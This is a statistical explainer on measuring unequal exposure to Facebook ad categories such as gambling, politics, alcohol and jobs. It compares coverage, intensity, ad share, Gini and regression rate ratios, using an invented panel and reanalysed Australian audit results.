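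The third case is a scam job ad, such as an offer of guaranteed monthly income from an employer that does not exist. Under the Facebook codebook, an annotator could mark it as both deceptive and an opportunity. But before the analysis, the researchers reduced each ad to one label using a fixed order of priority that puts "deceptive" before "opportunity", which means the scam does not count as a job ad. Gemini saw only the ad, so it could easily have put a convincing scam under education and careers, the category Chen and colleagues use to test whether some groups miss out on opportunities. A group that received mostly fake job offers would then appear well served.

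### Categories that are too broad

Even perfect labels can mislead if a category combines ads that reach different people. Suppose 150 of every 10,000 ads men see are for sports betting and 50 are for bingo, while for women the numbers are reversed. Both groups see 200 gambling ads per 10,000, so the ratio of men's exposure to women's is 1. But men see sports-betting ads at three times the rate women do, and women see bingo ads at three times the rate men do.

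The Facebook study grouped the kinds of ads that panel members most disliked as "problematic". With gender, race and education held constant, these ads made up a larger share of what older members saw than of what younger members saw, by 5.1 percentage points. But one kind of ad in the group, ads that Facebook's own rules may prohibit, made up a larger share of what younger members saw, by 0.3 points. These were under 1% of the labelled ads, so the group's total doesn't show this opposite difference.

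The same heading covers ads for financial products, which account for most of the gap between men and women on the panel. The annotators found both high-interest loans and ordinary savings accounts among these ads, so the men, who saw more of them, could have seen more bad offers, more useful ones or both.

Splitting a category leaves fewer ads in each part. "Sensitive: Other" had only 631 ads, and dividing them among gambling, alcohol, dieting and the rest would leave little to compare across 132 people. Chen and colleagues had far more data and still found most sensitive categories other than gambling, alcohol and politics too sparse to analyse. Researchers who test many small categories will also find some differences by chance, so it helps to choose the divisions before looking at who saw which ads.

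## Coverage, intensity and the other measures of exposure

Once every ad has a category, researchers have to reduce several hundred thousand rows of data to a few numbers for each group. They can do this in several ways, which sometimes disagree about which group saw more. Here is one week of ads from an invented panel of five women and five men:

| | Ads seen | Gambling ads | Gambling share |
|---|---|---|---|
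| Ana | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Beth | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Chloe | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Dina | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Eve | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Frank | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| George | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Hugo | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Ivan | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Jack | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Four of the women saw a gambling ad, compared with two of the men, but the men saw 21 gambling ads in total and the women saw four.

### Coverage and intensity

Chen and colleagues define two measures in the first version of their paper, from September 2025. (The version published in April 2026 leaves out the definitions and mentions differences in exposure only briefly.) For any demographic group and category of ads:

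Coverage = active users who saw at least one ad of the category ÷ all active users

Intensity = ads of the category that active users saw ÷ all active users

In the invented panel, coverage is 80% for women and 40% for men, while intensity is 0.8 for women and 4.2 for men.

An active user is someone who saw at least three ads of any kind within seven days. If an eleventh member, Kate, saw only two ads that week, one of them from a bookmaker, neither she nor her gambling ad would count. Without this rule, members who were on holiday or had removed the extension would count as people who saw no gambling ads, and both measures would be too low.

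Three ads is a low threshold, though. Someone who saw three ads had little chance of seeing one for gambling, yet counts as much as Frank, who saw 100. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* requires at least 30 ads over three months, which 132 of its 184 recruits reached. In the Australian data, the three-ad threshold probably excluded very little, because the researchers had already discarded visits with fewer than three ads, so any week with one complete visit would qualify.

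Coverage and intensity both appear to be weekly measures. The captions to the paper's charts describe coverage as the probability of seeing at least one ad within a seven-day window, and the two-year record contains about 100 such windows per user. For intensity, the captions give only "ads per active user", but the main text reports the gambling, politics and alcohol figures "per active user–week", where a user-week is one person's record for one week.

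The figures for gambling ads support this reading. Intensity was 0.58 for men and 0.30 for women. If those were two-year totals, the panel's 554 men and 318 women would have seen only about 420 gambling ads in total, or one in every thousand ads in the data. That seems too few for the same paper's week-by-week statistical models.

The definitions don't specify how to combine the weeks. Pooling all active user-weeks gives a member who was active for 80 weeks 80 times the weight of a member who was active for one. Averaging each person's weeks first gives every member the same weight. The two methods could give noticeably different results on a panel whose members contributed as unevenly as the Australian volunteers did.

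Weekly coverage also doesn't show how many different people saw the ads. Men's coverage for gambling was 23%, which could mean that the same 23% of men saw a gambling ad every week for two years and the rest never did, or that every man saw one in about a quarter of his weeks. The difference matters to anyone worried about gambling harm. Researchers could find out which is closer to the truth by calculating the fraction of weeks in which each person saw at least one gambling ad.

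### Reach and frequency

Advertisers use similar measures to plan and assess campaigns. Reach is the number or percentage of people who saw a campaign at least once. IAB (2025), a trade body for online advertising, defines average frequency as total impressions divided by reach. It explains that the two measures together show whether a campaign reached many people or reached a smaller group repeatedly.

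Coverage is essentially percentage reach, calculated for a whole category of ads instead of one campaign. Intensity is an average that includes people who saw none of the ads, whereas frequency, as Marketing Dictionary explains, is an average over only the people reached. In the invented panel, average frequency is 1 for the women and 10.5 for the men, while the men's intensity is 4.2.

The rating point is the closest equivalent of intensity. Google's *Cross-Media Reach* defines it as average frequency multiplied by percentage reach. The women's exposure is 1 × 80 = 80 points, and the men's is 10.5 × 40 = 420 points. Dividing by 100 gives the two intensities, 0.8 and 4.2.

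Google also lets advertisers count a person as reached only after two, three or more exposures, instead of one. Panel researchers could do the same. In the invented panel, coverage at five or more gambling ads is 0% for women and 20% for men. For studying people who see many gambling ads, this measure is more useful than ordinary coverage, which counts George, who saw one, the same as Frank, who saw twenty.

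Panel figures are not directly comparable with industry figures, because the industry can be stricter about what counts as an impression. For video ads, the Media Rating Council's *MRC Issues Final Version of Cross-Media Audience Measurement Standards For Video* requires all of an ad's pixels to be on screen for at least two continuous seconds. A browser extension can record an ad that the user scrolled past in half a second, so it may count more impressions for the same browsing.

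Advertisers can also limit how often each person sees their own ads, but these limits do not cap a person's exposure to a whole category of ads. *R&F-Inventory* (2026) describes reach and frequency contracts, which fix the audience, the dates and the maximum number of times a person can see the ad in a given period. If ten bookmakers each set a limit of two ads per person per week, one person could still see twenty gambling ads in a week.

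### Splitting intensity into two parts

A group's intensity can be high because many of its members see the ads or because a few members see a lot of them. A short calculation separates these possibilities. Let N be the number of active user-weeks in a group, E the number of those weeks with at least one ad of the category, and T the total number of ads of the category. Then:

T / N = (E / N) × (T / E)

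Intensity = coverage × mean number of ads among those exposed

The right-hand side multiplies and divides by E, so the equation always holds if coverage and intensity have the same denominator. It would fail if, for example, coverage counted people over two years while intensity counted user-weeks.

If both of the Australian measures are weekly, dividing intensity by coverage gives the mean number of gambling ads in a week when someone saw any. The last column of this table is calculated that way from the figures that Chen and colleagues report:

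| Group | Coverage | Intensity | Mean among those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 23% | 0.58 | 2.5 |
| Women | 13% | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Unemployed and looking for work | 37% | 1.40 | 3.8 |
| Employed full time | 18% | 0.38 | 2.1 |
| Left school before Year 12 | 34% | 1.38 | 4.1 |
| Postgraduate degree | 15% | 0.29 | 1.9 |

Men's intensity was 1.9 times women's, and nearly all of that difference came from coverage, which was 1.8 times as high. In weeks when they saw any gambling ads, men and women saw similar numbers of them. Rounding in the published figures could explain almost all of the small remaining gap.

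Job-seekers were about twice as likely as full-time workers to see a gambling ad in a given week, and those who saw any saw 1.8 times as many as exposed full-time workers. These two differences, which are similar in size, together make job-seekers' intensity 3.7 times as high. The two differences are also similar in size for education. Early school-leavers had 2.3 times the coverage of people with postgraduate degrees, and those exposed saw 2.1 times as many ads.

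A higher number among those exposed could mean that bookmakers were pursuing people who had already shown an interest in betting, or that job-seekers spent more time on Facebook and saw more ads of every kind. Job-seekers' intensity for political ads was 4.79, compared with 1.90 for full-time workers, which suggests that time on Facebook was part of the reason. It was probably not all of it, since a difference in gambling ads remains in the paper's regression models, which control for the total number of ads each person saw.

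### Why people who see more ads have higher coverage

Someone who sees more ads of all kinds has more chances to see one for gambling. If each ad has the same probability p of being a gambling ad, regardless of the others, then the probability of seeing at least one among n ads is:

Coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, coverage is 18% among people who see 20 ads a week and 45% among people who see 60. The average visit in the Australian data contained about seven ads, so 20 ads is roughly three visits and 60 is roughly nine. A group that visits Facebook more often can therefore have 2.5 times the coverage of another group even though gambling ads make up the same fraction of the ads each group sees.

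The size of the gap depends on how long the researchers observe people:

| Window | Coverage at 20 ads a week | Coverage at 60 ads a week | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 3% | 8% | 2.9 |
| One week | 18% | 45% | 2.5 |
| Four weeks | 55% | 91% | 1.6 |
| One year | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Over a long enough window, nearly everyone sees at least one gambling ad, so coverage no longer differs between the groups. Intensity still differs, because the second group sees three times as many gambling ads over any window. But intensity is just as sensitive as coverage to time spent on the app.

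*Exposed* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) shows coverage approaching 100%, though for online tracking rather than ads. It uses a month of web browsing by 1,134 US adults in June 2022. About half the panel had encountered an ad tracker or third-party cookie within 12 hours, nearly 80% within 48 hours, and over 99% by the end of the month, which leaves almost no room for coverage to differ between groups.

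Studies that cover different lengths of time therefore cannot be compared on coverage alone. The Ad Observatory's figure for baby formula ads, more than a quarter of members aged 16 to 44, covers a year, while the 23% figure for men and gambling ads covers a single week. Although the two percentages are similar, the weekly one represents far more advertising.

Real gambling ads are also more concentrated in particular people or weeks than the formula assumes. If they were scattered at random across men's weeks, an intensity of 0.58 would produce coverage of about 44%, but the published figure is 23%. For women, random scattering would produce 26%, compared with the published 13%. Some members may have used Facebook much more than others or attracted more interest from bookmakers, and bookmakers may have advertised more heavily around big races.

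All this matters only if groups differ in how many ads they see. The Markup, a US news organisation, found some evidence that they do. From December 2020 through February 2021, its Citizen Browser project used software to capture the top 10 to 20 posts in the Facebook feeds of more than 2,500 Americans several times a day. The journalists then calculated the average number of ads per capture.

The largest differences were between states. Panel members in Georgia and Pennsylvania had just under 2.4 ads per capture, while those in Iowa, Connecticut, Louisiana and Wisconsin had about 1.9. For part of this time, Georgia was the only state where Facebook allowed political ads. People aged 25 to 34 had the most ads of any age group, and Black members had more than white members. Women had slightly more than men, at 2.19 and 2.08. The Markup could not determine the reasons for these differences.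 Facebook objected that the panel was too small to reflect advertising across the platform.

The gap between 1.9 and 2.4 is about 26%. If one group saw 20 ads a week and another saw 26% more, then at a 1% gambling share their coverage would be 18% and 22%. That effect is modest, but it is only part of the possible difference. Ads per capture measures how densely ads are packed at the top of a feed, while the total number of ads a person sees also depends on how much they scroll. Somebody who looks at Facebook for two minutes a day could have the same score as somebody who scrolls for three hours.

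Differences in exposure can come mainly from differences in use. In the tracking study, Shen and colleagues counted the trackers each person encountered, both in total and per website visit. With other characteristics held constant, college graduates encountered about 16,000 more third-party cookies in the month than people with no education beyond high school, against an average of 32,000. Per visit, they encountered only 0.8 more, against an average of 6.1, so the total gap came mainly from graduates browsing more.

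In one case, the number of tracked visits and the share of visits tracked ranked age groups in opposite orders. The researchers measured how much of each person's browsing was visible to the organisation that tracked the most of it, which was nearly always Google. People aged 65 and over had about 1,400 more visits tracked than people under 25, but the tracked share of their visits was 6.6 percentage points lower.

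A researcher can remove the effect of volume from coverage by comparing equal numbers of ads. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) uses a similar method for news recommendations. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the articles recommended to each user, equal in size to the number the user clicked, and recalculates the measure each time. For ads, a researcher could draw 20 at random from each person's week, check whether any were for gambling, and average over many draws. The group that saw 60 ads a week would then have a coverage of about 18%, the same as the group that saw 20. However, the method excludes anyone who saw fewer than 20 ads, and the result no longer describes what people experienced. Men who see more gambling ads because they spend longer on Facebook would appear no more exposed than women.

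### Ad share

A simpler way to adjust for the number of ads each person saw is to calculate ad share, the fraction of those ads that belong to a category. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* uses shares of each person's "ad diet", meaning all the ads they saw, because its panel members used Facebook to very different extents. Problematic ads made up 12% of the average member's ad diet and 10% of the median member's, but for some members the share was more than three times the median.

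A group's ad share can be calculated in two ways. Averaging the members' individual shares, which gives each member equal weight, produces 6% for the invented women and 4.4% for the men. Pooling the group's ads and dividing the gambling ads by the total, which gives each ad equal weight, produces 4/80, or 5%, for the women and 21/300, or 7%, for the men. The men's share is higher than the women's only when the ads are pooled, because Frank saw a third of all the men's ads and a fifth of his were for gambling.

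Individual shares are unreliable for people who see few ads. Ana's one gambling ad made up 10% of her total, but it would have made up 33% if she had seen only three ads that week. Researchers can reduce the problem by using a longer period or setting a higher minimum number of ads per person.

Ad share can also change when exposure to the category does not. If a man sees two gambling ads among 40 in November and two among 80 in December, when shops advertise more, his gambling share halves from 5% to 2.5%. Two people with the same share can also see very different numbers of gambling ads. George saw one among 50 ads, a share of 2%, and someone who saw five among 250 would have the same share.

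Ad share does not completely remove the effect of time spent on the app either, because the mix of ads may change with the length of the visit. Platforms space out each advertiser's ads, so someone who scrolls for hours may see the usual auction winners and also ads that rarely reach lighter users.

The Northeastern researchers, who could not see advertisers' budgets, also argue that comparing shares helps control for differences in what advertisers pay. This is less convincing. Shares adjust for how many ads someone saw, but not for how much each advertiser was willing to pay to reach them, so bookmakers who pay extra to reach young men will still raise the share of young men's ads that are for gambling.

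### Repeated ads and a few heavy viewers

An ad that appears three times in a person's feed adds three to intensity but counts only once towards coverage. The Northeastern panel recorded 165,556 impressions, nearly two for each different ad. According to *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, members saw a given ad a median of two times, and only about 5% of the ads appeared more than three times to the same person. Counting different ads instead of impressions would therefore reduce intensity by roughly half.

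Whether to count impressions or different ads depends on the purpose of the study. Impressions suit a study of the pressure on someone who is trying to stop gambling, because repetition matters there. A study of how many different offers people receive should count different ads. If men and women each see ten gambling impressions, but the men see ten different offers from bookmakers and the women see one bingo ad ten times, intensity alone will not show the difference.

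Intensity is also a mean, so one person can change it greatly. Without Frank, the men's intensity falls from 4.2 to 0.25, well below the women's 0.8. The men's coverage changes much less, from 40% to 25%.

A similar problem could affect small groups in the Australian data, which include only 34 people looking for work. If all of them were active in the same week, an intensity of 1.40 would represent about 48 gambling ads. If one person saw 30 of those, the other 33 would average only about 0.5, not much more than the 0.38 for full-time workers. The published averages cannot rule this out. Researchers could check by recalculating intensity without the most exposed person in each group, or by capping the count at, say, ten ads per person per week. The median would not help much, because most people see no gambling ads in a typical week, so it would be zero for both groups.

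The Gini coefficient, which economists often use to describe income inequality, measures how unevenly exposure is spread. For n people:

Gini = sum of the differences between every pair of people ÷ (n² × mean)

A Gini coefficient of 0 means that everyone saw the same number of ads, and a coefficient close to 1 means that almost all the ads went to very few people. Among the five women, Eve saw one gambling ad fewer than each of the other four, who all saw the same number. The differences add up to 4, so the coefficient is 4 / (25 × 0.8), or 0.2. For the men, the differences add up to 82, and the coefficient is 82 / (25 × 4.2), or 0.78.

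On the Northeastern panel, 36 of the 132 members received 80% of the impressions of deceptive ads. Neutral ads were more evenly spread, with 60 members receiving 80% of the impressions. They still had a Gini coefficient of 0.48, partly because some members used Facebook more than others. The researchers therefore compared the deceptive ads' coefficient of 0.69 with a baseline of 0.48 rather than 0.

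Even in that comparison, part of the gap between deceptive and neutral ads may reflect how few deceptive ads there were. The researchers labelled 542 ads as deceptive, about four per member. If every member had been equally likely to receive each of those ads, the Gini coefficient would still have been about 0.27, because some people would have received one or two by chance and others six or seven. Chance makes very little difference to the coefficient for neutral ads, because there were over 20,000 of them.

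The Gini coefficient also does not show who is most exposed. It would stay the same if Frank and Jack swapped ads, or if Frank were replaced by a woman who saw the same ads. To compare demographic groups, researchers need to combine it with one of the other measures.

### Choosing a measure

For the ten invented people, the results are as follows:

| Measure | Women | Men | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
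| Coverage | 80% | 40% | Women |
| Intensity | 0.8 | 4.2 | Men |
| Mean among those exposed | 1 | 10.5 | Men |
| Ad share, averaged over members | 6% | 4.4% | Women |
| Ad share, pooled | 5% | 7% | Men |
| Gini coefficient | 0.20 | 0.78 | Men |

None of these figures is wrong, but they answer different questions:

- How many people in the group see any gambling ads? Use coverage, with a stated window.
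- How much gambling advertising does the group receive per person? Use intensity.
- How much do people see if they see any? Use the mean among those exposed.
- How prominent is gambling among the ads that an average member sees? Use ad share, averaged over members.
- What fraction of all the ads shown to the group are for gambling? Use pooled ad share.
- Does a small number of people receive most of the ads? Use the Gini coefficient, or coverage at five or more ads.

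The choice of measure can affect which policies look effective. Chen and colleagues suggest that platforms could limit how often people see gambling ads, whichever company placed them. A limit of five a week would cut the men's total from 21 to 6 and their intensity from 4.2 to 1.2, but coverage would stay at 40% for men and 80% for women. A regulator that tracked only coverage would see no effect, although Frank would be seeing 15 fewer gambling ads a week.

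Ad share is usually the better starting point for finding out why groups differ, because it largely removes differences in how much people use the app. Coverage and intensity mix those differences with the choices of advertisers and the platform. Researchers still cannot tell what caused a gap from ad share alone. A study that reports coverage or intensity should also give the average number of ads of all kinds that each group saw, so that readers can judge how much of the gap comes from time spent on the app.

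## Comparing groups: rate ratios and the Australian results

Ad share adjusts for how many ads each person saw, but a gap in ad share between men and women can still come from another difference between them. If the men on a panel are more likely than the women to be unemployed, and unemployed people see more gambling ads, the men will have a higher gambling share even if gender itself makes no difference. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these overlapping attributes with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how exposure varies with each attribute when the others stay the same.

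The Australian results are reported as rate ratios. A rate ratio is the share of ads seen by one group that belong to a given category, divided by the same share for a reference group. If gambling ads make up 2% of the ads men see and 1% of the ads women see, the rate ratio for men compared with women is 2.

After filtering, the audit covers 435,314 impressions and 891 members from 2021 to 2023. The researchers fitted the regression separately to ads for gambling, politics, alcohol, and education and careers.

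### From weekly counts to rate ratios

The method works as follows:

1. For each member and each week, count the ads in the category and the ads of all kinds. A member who was active for 50 weeks contributes 50 rows of data.
2. Attach six attributes from the member's questionnaire to every row: gender, age, income, education, employment and party preference.
3. Choose a reference group for each attribute. Here these are women, people aged 25 to 34, people earning A$156,000 or more, people with a bachelor's degree, full-time workers, and people with no party preference.
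4. Find the multipliers that best fit the counts in this formula:

Expected category ads = total ads seen × base rate × one multiplier for each attribute

The base rate is the rate for someone in all six reference groups. Each multiplier is a rate ratio, and the multiplier for a reference group is 1.

If the base rate for gambling ads is 0.5%, a woman in all six reference groups who sees 40 ads in a week can expect 0.2 of them to be for gambling. The study's ratio for men is 2.25, so a man who is otherwise the same can expect 0.45. The ratio for people looking for work is 2.89, so the same man can expect 1.3 if he is looking for work.

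Statisticians usually write the formula with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

log(expected category ads) = log(total ads seen) + β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + … + β₆

Here β₀ is the log of the base rate, the other six terms correspond to the person's six attributes, and each rate ratio is e raised to its β. The total number of ads is an offset, a term whose coefficient the researchers fix at 1 instead of estimating. This assumes that someone who sees twice as many ads will see twice as many gambling ads, which may not hold if longer visits bring a different mix of ads.

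The regression is of a type called negative binomial, which suits counts that are mostly zero but occasionally high. The simpler Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. The negative binomial model adds a term:

Variance = mean + α × mean²

The researchers estimate α from the data. If α is 4 and the mean is 0.5 ads a week, the variance is 1.5, three times the variance of a Poisson model with the same mean.

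The last step accounts for repeated observations of the same person. A man who follows horse racing may see bookmakers' ads every week, and treating his 50 weeks as 50 independent observations would make the results look much more certain than they are. Chen and colleagues therefore clustered the standard errors by user, which allows for any resemblance among one person's weeks. Clustering changes only the estimated uncertainty, so someone active for 80 weeks still has far more influence on the ratio than someone active for two.

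Each 95% confidence interval is the log of the ratio plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted back into a ratio. For job-seekers and gambling ads, the log of the ratio is 1.06 and the standard error is about 0.40, so the interval runs from 0.28 to 1.84 on the log scale, or about 1.3 to 6.3 as a ratio.

### Gambling ads

These are the statistically significant results for gambling (p below 0.05), from the model without interactions:

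| Group | Compared with | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 2.25 | 1.63–3.10 |
| Left school before Year 12 | Bachelor's degree | 2.48 | 1.28–4.80 |
| Unemployed, looking for work | Employed full time | 2.89 | 1.32–6.33 |
| Unemployed, not looking | Employed full time | 2.02 | 1.02–3.97 |
| $104,000–$155,999 | $156,000 or more | 2.19 | 1.20–4.02 |
| $91,000–$103,999 | $156,000 or more | 1.95 | 1.09–3.47 |
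| $65,000–$77,999 | $156,000 or more | 1.97 | 1.08–3.58 |
| $26,000–$33,799 | $156,000 or more | 1.98 | 1.03–3.80 |
| $20,800–$25,999 | $156,000 or more | 2.02 | 1.03–3.94 |

The ratio for men has the narrowest interval, and even its lower end corresponds to a rate 63% higher than women's. The ratios for job-seekers and early school-leavers are higher but much less precise. For job-seekers, the data are compatible with anything from a rate a third higher than that of full-time workers to one six times as high.

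Chen and colleagues read the income results as consistent with more gambling ads going to people with fewer economic resources. The results don't support that very well, because the ratios should then rise as income falls. Instead, all five ratios are close to 2, and the highest is for people earning $104,000 to $155,999, the second-highest bracket. A simpler reading is that the 77 members in the top bracket saw unusually few gambling ads, which makes every other bracket look high by comparison.

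### Politics, alcohol, and education and careers

More groups differed significantly for political ads than for any other category:

| Group | Compared with | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 1.63 | 1.32–2.02 |
| Aged 55–64 | Aged 25–34 | 1.54 | 1.12–2.12 |
| Aged 65–74 | Aged 25–34 | 1.44 | 1.00–2.06 |
| Postgraduate degree | Bachelor's degree | 1.43 | 1.15–1.78 |
| Unemployed, looking for work | Employed full time | 1.84 | 1.08–3.12 |
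| Greens | No party | 1.49 | 1.15–1.92 |
| Labor | No party | 1.51 | 1.14–2.00 |
| Other party | No party | 1.70 | 1.06–2.75 |
| $91,000–$103,999 | $156,000 or more | 1.88 | 1.28–2.77 |
| $41,600–$51,999 | $156,000 or more | 2.01 | 1.19–3.41 |
| $26,000–$33,799 | $156,000 or more | 1.92 | 1.25–2.95 |
| $20,800–$25,999 | $156,000 or more | 1.54 | 1.01–2.36 |

People with a party preference probably see more political ads partly because they are more likely to follow parties and campaign groups online, but timing may also explain some of the difference. Political advertising peaks before elections, and the published formula has no term for the week. Many members joined in April and May 2022, during the federal election campaign. Someone who joined in May and removed the extension in June would have a record made up largely of election weeks. If Greens and Labor supporters were more likely to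 join and leave around the election than people with no party preference, their ratios of about 1.5 would partly reflect when they took part. Adding a term for each week would solve this, because the model would then compare people who were active at the same time.

For alcohol, only three results were significant:

| Group | Compared with | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 2.19 | 1.64–2.92 |
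| Aged 65–74 | Aged 25–34 | 0.41 | 0.23–0.73 |
| Aged 75 and over | Aged 25–34 | 0.22 | 0.09–0.52 |

A ratio below 1 means a lower rate than the reference group's. People aged 75 and over saw alcohol ads at 22% of the rate of the reference group, people aged 25 to 34, so the younger group's rate was about 4.5 times as high. The paper also describes alcohol ads as concentrated in midlife, based on unadjusted averages that peak at ages 45 to 54. In the regression, however, no age group under 65 differs significantly from the reference group.

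For education and careers, where the concern is that some groups may miss out, nine results were significant:

| Group | Compared with | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 25–34 | 1.88 | 1.45–2.45 |
| Aged 65–74 | Aged 25–34 | 0.74 | 0.56–0.97 |
| Postgraduate degree | Bachelor's degree | 1.35 | 1.16–1.56 |
| Employed part time | Employed full time | 1.29 | 1.06–1.56 |
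| Unemployed, looking for work | Employed full time | 1.49 | 1.00–2.23 |
| Retired | Employed full time | 0.77 | 0.59–0.99 |
| $78,000–$90,999 | $156,000 or more | 1.36 | 1.00–1.84 |
| $52,000–$64,999 | $156,000 or more | 0.72 | 0.56–0.91 |
| $26,000–$33,799 | $156,000 or more | 1.49 | 1.00–2.21 |

Most of these results are what one would expect. Young adults and job-seekers saw more of these ads, and retired people saw fewer. The income results go up and down with no obvious pattern, and at least some of them may be due to chance.

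The paper finds no evidence of systematic exclusion. That is a fair description, but the audit could easily have missed a moderate gap. The interval for job-seekers implies a standard error of about 0.2, so a group's measured rate would have to be a third lower than the reference group's for the difference to be significant. Early school-leavers, a group of only 45 people, do not appear in the table. They could have seen as many of these ads as graduates did, or noticeably fewer.

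### What "holding other attributes constant" means

Each ratio compares people who differ in one attribute and match on the other five, but readers often want to compare groups that differ in several. For education and careers, the ratio for people aged 65 to 74 is 0.74 and the ratio for retired people is 0.77. Most people in their early seventies are retired, unlike most people around 30. Comparing a retired 70-year-old with a 30-year-old who works full time means multiplying the two ratios, which gives 0.57, a larger gap than either ratio shows alone.

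The age ratio on its own compares 70-year-olds with 30-year-olds who have the same employment status. A panel contains few working 70-year-olds and hardly any retired 30-year-olds, so this comparison relies heavily on the assumption that the multipliers combine the same way for everyone.

Job-seekers' raw intensity for gambling ads was 3.7 times that of full-time workers, and the adjusted ratio was 2.89. The raw figure includes the effect of seeing more ads of every kind, and of any differences in age, gender, education, income and party. It is the better measure of how much gambling advertising job-seekers receive. The adjusted figure is more useful for testing whether employment status predicts exposure beyond what the other attributes predict.

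Even then, holding income constant can remove too much. Losing a job usually lowers a person's income. If bookmakers' ads go to people on low incomes, some of the extra ads that job-seekers receive are a consequence of unemployment, but the model counts them as an effect of income. Similarly, leaving school early affects both the jobs people get and what they earn, so adjusting for employment and income leaves out any extra gambling ads that early school-leavers receive because they are poorer or out of work.

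Adjustment can also widen a gap. Men's raw intensity for gambling ads was 1.9 times women's, but the adjusted ratio is 2.25. The published figures don't show why. The women on the panel may have seen more ads in total each week, or more of the men may have belonged to groups that see few gambling ads, such as the top income bracket.

People aged 75 and over had the highest raw intensity for political ads of any age group, but their adjusted rate was not significantly different from that of people aged 25 to 34. They may have seen more ads of every kind, or their other attributes may account for the difference. The group, with only 52 people, may also have been too small for the model to detect a real difference.

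### How to read an interaction

The main model has a single multiplier for men, whatever their income. An interaction between gender and income allows that multiplier to vary. When Chen and colleagues added this interaction for gambling ads, the ratio for men rose from 2.25 to 16.87, with an interval of 6.37 to 44.65.

It would be wrong to conclude that men saw 17 times as many gambling ads as women. Once the interaction is in the model, the ratio for men applies only to the reference income bracket, $156,000 or more. To find the gap in another bracket, multiply 16.87 by that bracket's interaction ratio:

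| Income | Interaction ratio | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|
| $156,000 or more | 1 (reference) | 16.9 |
| $104,000–$155,999 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| $65,000–$77,999 | 0.16 | 2.7 |
| $52,000–$64,999 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| $41,600–$51,999 | 0.22 | 3.7 |
| $33,800–$41,599 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| $26,000–$33,799 | 0.17 | 2.9 |
| $20,800–$25,999 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| $1–$15,599 | 0.09 | 1.5 |

The table leaves out three brackets whose interaction ratios were not significant. In the others, men's rate ranged from about the same as women's to nearly four times as high. The gap of 16.9 is far outside that range.

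The model's income ratios for women help to explain why. Women earning $104,000 to $155,999 saw gambling ads at 26.52 times the rate of women in the top bracket (interval 9.42 to 74.67). For men, the same comparison gives 26.52 × 0.07, or about 1.9, so men in the top bracket were not especially exposed. Women in that bracket saw almost no gambling ads, and dividing by a rate close to zero produces a very large ratio.

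The top bracket has only 77 members. If women made up the same share of it as of the whole panel, about 27 were women, though the real number may be lower because high earners are more often men. Suppose these women saw 5 gambling ads among 10,000 ads of all kinds. A ratio of 16.87 would then mean that men saw about 84 per 10,000. One more woman who saw 20 gambling ads would raise the women's count to 25 and lower the ratio to about 3.4.

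The same women probably affect the main model's income results too, because every income ratio in that model uses the top bracket as its reference. Among men alone, the ratios for the brackets in the table range from about 1.0 to 2.3.

For political ads, the interaction results are weaker. The gap between men and women was 2.13 times as large at $104,000 to $155,999 as in the top income bracket (interval 1.10 to 4.13), and 2.37 times as large at $33,800 to $41,599 (1.03 to 5.46). The lower bounds of both intervals are close to 1, and these are the only two significant ratios out of eleven.

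### Small groups and many tests

The result for job-seekers rests on 34 people, and the panel's 857 other members do not make up for this. *Inference with few treated units* (2025), a paper on measuring policy or treatment effects, explains that the reliability of standard methods depends on the number of units in the smaller group, not on their share of the sample. Clustered standard errors come out too small when only a few clusters have the attribute in question, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers. With a single such cluster, they can be too small by a factor of five or more, though the problem often fades quickly as the number of such clusters rises.

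Each panel member is a cluster, so the relevant count here is the 34 job-seekers. Both works deal mainly with other kinds of regression, but their concern applies here too. Thirty-four clusters is far better than one or two, and the standard error for job-seekers' gambling ads would have to be about 35% larger before the interval included 1. That could happen if a handful of the 34 supplied most of the weeks, which is plausible given how unevenly members contributed. A simple check would be to refit the model with each job-seeker removed in turn. If removing one person lowered the ratio from 2.9 to 1.5, the original estimate would reflect that person more than job-seekers as a group.

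Another problem is the number of comparisons. The main model has about 29 coefficients: one for gender, six for age, eleven for income, three for education, four for employment and four for party. Four such models give about 116 tests. At the 5% level, five or six of these would be expected to be significant even if the groups did not differ.

Chen and colleagues found 33, so chance cannot explain the overall pattern. It could still explain some individual results, especially those whose intervals barely exclude 1. An unusual reference group can also skew several results at once. If the 77 top earners happened to see few political ads, for example, several income ratios would be too high.

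One way to allow for the number of tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 116 tests, a result needs a p-value below about 0.0004. Five results pass:

- men and gambling ads
- men and political ads
- men and alcohol ads
- people aged 18 to 24 and education and careers ads
- people with postgraduate degrees and education and careers ads

The gambling results for early school-leavers (p = 0.007) and job-seekers (p = 0.008) do not pass the Bonferroni correction, which is strict because it limits the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. With a limit of 5%, 12 of the 33 results pass, and the two gambling results narrowly miss. With a limit of 10%, 19 pass, including both of them. The evidence that job-seekers and early school-leavers on this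 panel saw a higher rate of gambling ads is therefore reasonable but not conclusive, while the evidence for men is strong.

The less certain ratios are probably too high as well, because the published tables list only significant results. With a standard error of 0.40, a ratio for job-seekers had to be at least 2.2 to be significant. A true ratio of 1.5 would have appeared in the tables only if the study had overestimated it. A full table with all 29 ratios for each category would avoid this problem and let readers see which groups had similar rates and which were too small to measure.

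The interaction model gives nearly the same ratios for gambling ads, 2.87 for job-seekers and 2.55 for early school-leavers. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of model, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the data come from the same 34 job-seekers and 45 early school-leavers. A new panel with a few hundred people in each group would be much more informative.

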